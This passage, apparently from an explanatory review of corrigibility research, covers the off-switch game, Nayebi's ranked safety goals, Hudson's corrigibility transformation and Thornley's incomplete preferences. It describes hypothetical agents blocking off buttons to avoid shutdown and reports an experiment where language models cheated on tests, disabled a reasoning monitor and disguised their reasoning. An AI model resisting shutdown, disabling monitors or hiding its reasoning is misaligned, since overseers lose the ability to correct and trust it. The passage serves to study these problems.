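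The off-switch game therefore works best when the AI's account of what people might want is roughly right, because the AI then has a good reason to listen to them. But people most need the switch when that account is wrong, which is the case corrigibility is supposed to cover.

### Putting obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids this problem by rewarding obedience directly. The five ranked goals in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* are as follows:

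1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have little impact, according to a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything.
5. Do the task.

The AI multiplies its score for each of these goals by a weight and adds up the results, and the gaps between the weights enforce the ranking. Suppose the task score runs from −1 to 1, and any impact at all lowers the impact score by at least 0.1 before weighting. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Telling a lie changes the truthfulness score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 44 points. The most the AI could gain from the impact and task goals together is 23, so lying is never worthwhile.

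Nayebi proves that, in a version of the off-switch game with one decision, such an AI always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has no measured impact. It does the task as well as these rules allow. This holds even if the person often makes mistakes, because the AI gets its reward for waiting no matter what the person decides. The drawback is that someone must approve every action, and Branwen thought this delay would make people prefer agents.

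The bound for many decisions is much weaker than it first appears. The probability of ever breaking a rule is at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε measures the errors in the AI's learned goals and its planning, C depends on the gaps between the weights, T is the number of decisions, and γ is the discount factor. The proof also requires those gaps to be large compared with everything the AI could gain later. The proof's conditions can all hold only if γ is below 1/11, which means the AI would have to value a reward one step away at less than a tenth of an immediate one.

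With such a small γ, the sum in brackets grows fast. If γ is 0.05, it is about 168,000 after five decisions and 540 billion after ten. The bound would be informative about a long task only if the goals were almost perfect. A further result, that people benefit overall, holds only if the AI's safe behaviour achieves the highest possible task score in every situation and there is no error at all.

The design also partly assumes the fourth of the 2015 requirements, because the designers must ensure that every agent the AI creates has the same five goals. An attacker could change those goals, and Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every altered AI, whether it will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. The paper reports no experiments, and its proofs don't yet support using the design for an agent that works for hours.

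### Acting as though it could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes keeping the AI's original goal and changing how training rewards it. A robot might have to cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down, in a room where pressing a button elsewhere prevents such requests. If the robot can ignore requests, it will walk straight across and do so. If the designers forbid ignoring requests, it will press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it may keep returning to the square until it receives a request.

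Hudson's method first gives the robot a free way to refuse any request, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one. It then scores every action as though the robot were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting:

reward = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the robot accepts

Q is the total reward the robot expects under its original goal. The numbers in this example are invented, and δ is 1.

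| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight across, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Walk straight across, accept requests | 2 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 9 |

The robot now walks straight across and accepts any request. Like MONA, the method trains each action only on an immediate reward, but the AI, not an overseer, forecasts the later benefits. The robot receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't increase the reward by tampering with its goal afterwards.

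The method also avoids the coin trick. An arm that presses the button after tails wouldn't help the AI, because the AI is scored as if it refuses the request and still gets 0 for tails.

Hudson proved that an AI with the new goal has no incentive to avoid updates and performs as well as it would with the original goal until someone asks for an update. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the AI's survival or on keeping its goal. It also assumes that preventing an update always involves at least a small loss for the AI. If the AI could disable the button without any loss, the new reward wouldn't discourage it. To meet the fourth requirement, Hudson adds a large penalty for creating agents that resist correction, but somebody has to specify which actions create such agents.

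In a gridworld test, requests to shut down had a 90% chance of appearing. Agents trained with the new reward accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in the two versions of the test where it was possible. No other method exceeded 10%, including one that rewarded agents heavily for shutting down. In another test, agents collected fruit and could receive an update that changed which fruit they wanted. Agents trained with the new reward accepted the update about 95–98% of the time, compared with 5% for agents trained ordinarily. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful but less well when it was scarce.

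Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in a prompt. The models had to cheat on impossible programming tests while a monitor read their reasoning and could shut them down. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the new goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

The first result means little, because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to actually disable it. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, since the same prompt still said that disguise could help them avoid detection. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, as instructed. An AI trained this way would likewise keep pursuing a bad goal until somebody noticed, and Hudson acknowledges that it could do a lot of damage before then.

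### An AI that doesn't compare long lives with short ones

Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes abandoning part of it, the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. His agents have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. They can prefer making five paperclips before stopping at noon to making four, but have no preference between stopping at noon and continuing until evening.

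Having no preference between two options is different from considering them equally good. If an agent considers them equally good, adding one paperclip to either should make it choose that one. An agent with no preference can remain undecided even after the paperclip is added.

Suppose an agent will make 5 paperclips if someone shuts it down at noon and 12 if it runs until evening. Blocking the off button reduces each total by one, to 4 and 11, and lowers the chance of a shutdown at noon from 90% to 10%. An ordinary maximiser expects 5.7 paperclips if it leaves the button alone and 10.3 if it blocks it, so it blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares 5 with 4 and 12 with 11. Blocking the button is worse in both comparisons, so this agent leaves it alone.

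To make useful decisions under uncertainty, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time. Hudson objects that it will treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the agent gives noon and evening equal weight and can use 2 paperclips in the morning to get a tool that adds 5 by evening. Getting the tool lowers the noon total from 5 to 3 and raises the evening total from 12 to 15, so the agent gets it even if it is 99.9% likely to shut down at noon. Hudson argues that this can reduce performance and that the agent still isn't fully corrigible.

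Thornley and colleagues tested an early version in 2024, in gridworlds where agents collected coins and could press a button to delay the end of the game. During training, agents earned less reward if they kept choosing games of the same length. They learned to collect coins effectively in both short and long games, and to choose between the two more or less at random. Training can therefore produce the pattern of choices Thornley wants in a very simple agent. The agents had no person to deceive and no way to build a successor, so the experiment couldn't test most of what Soares and colleagues required.
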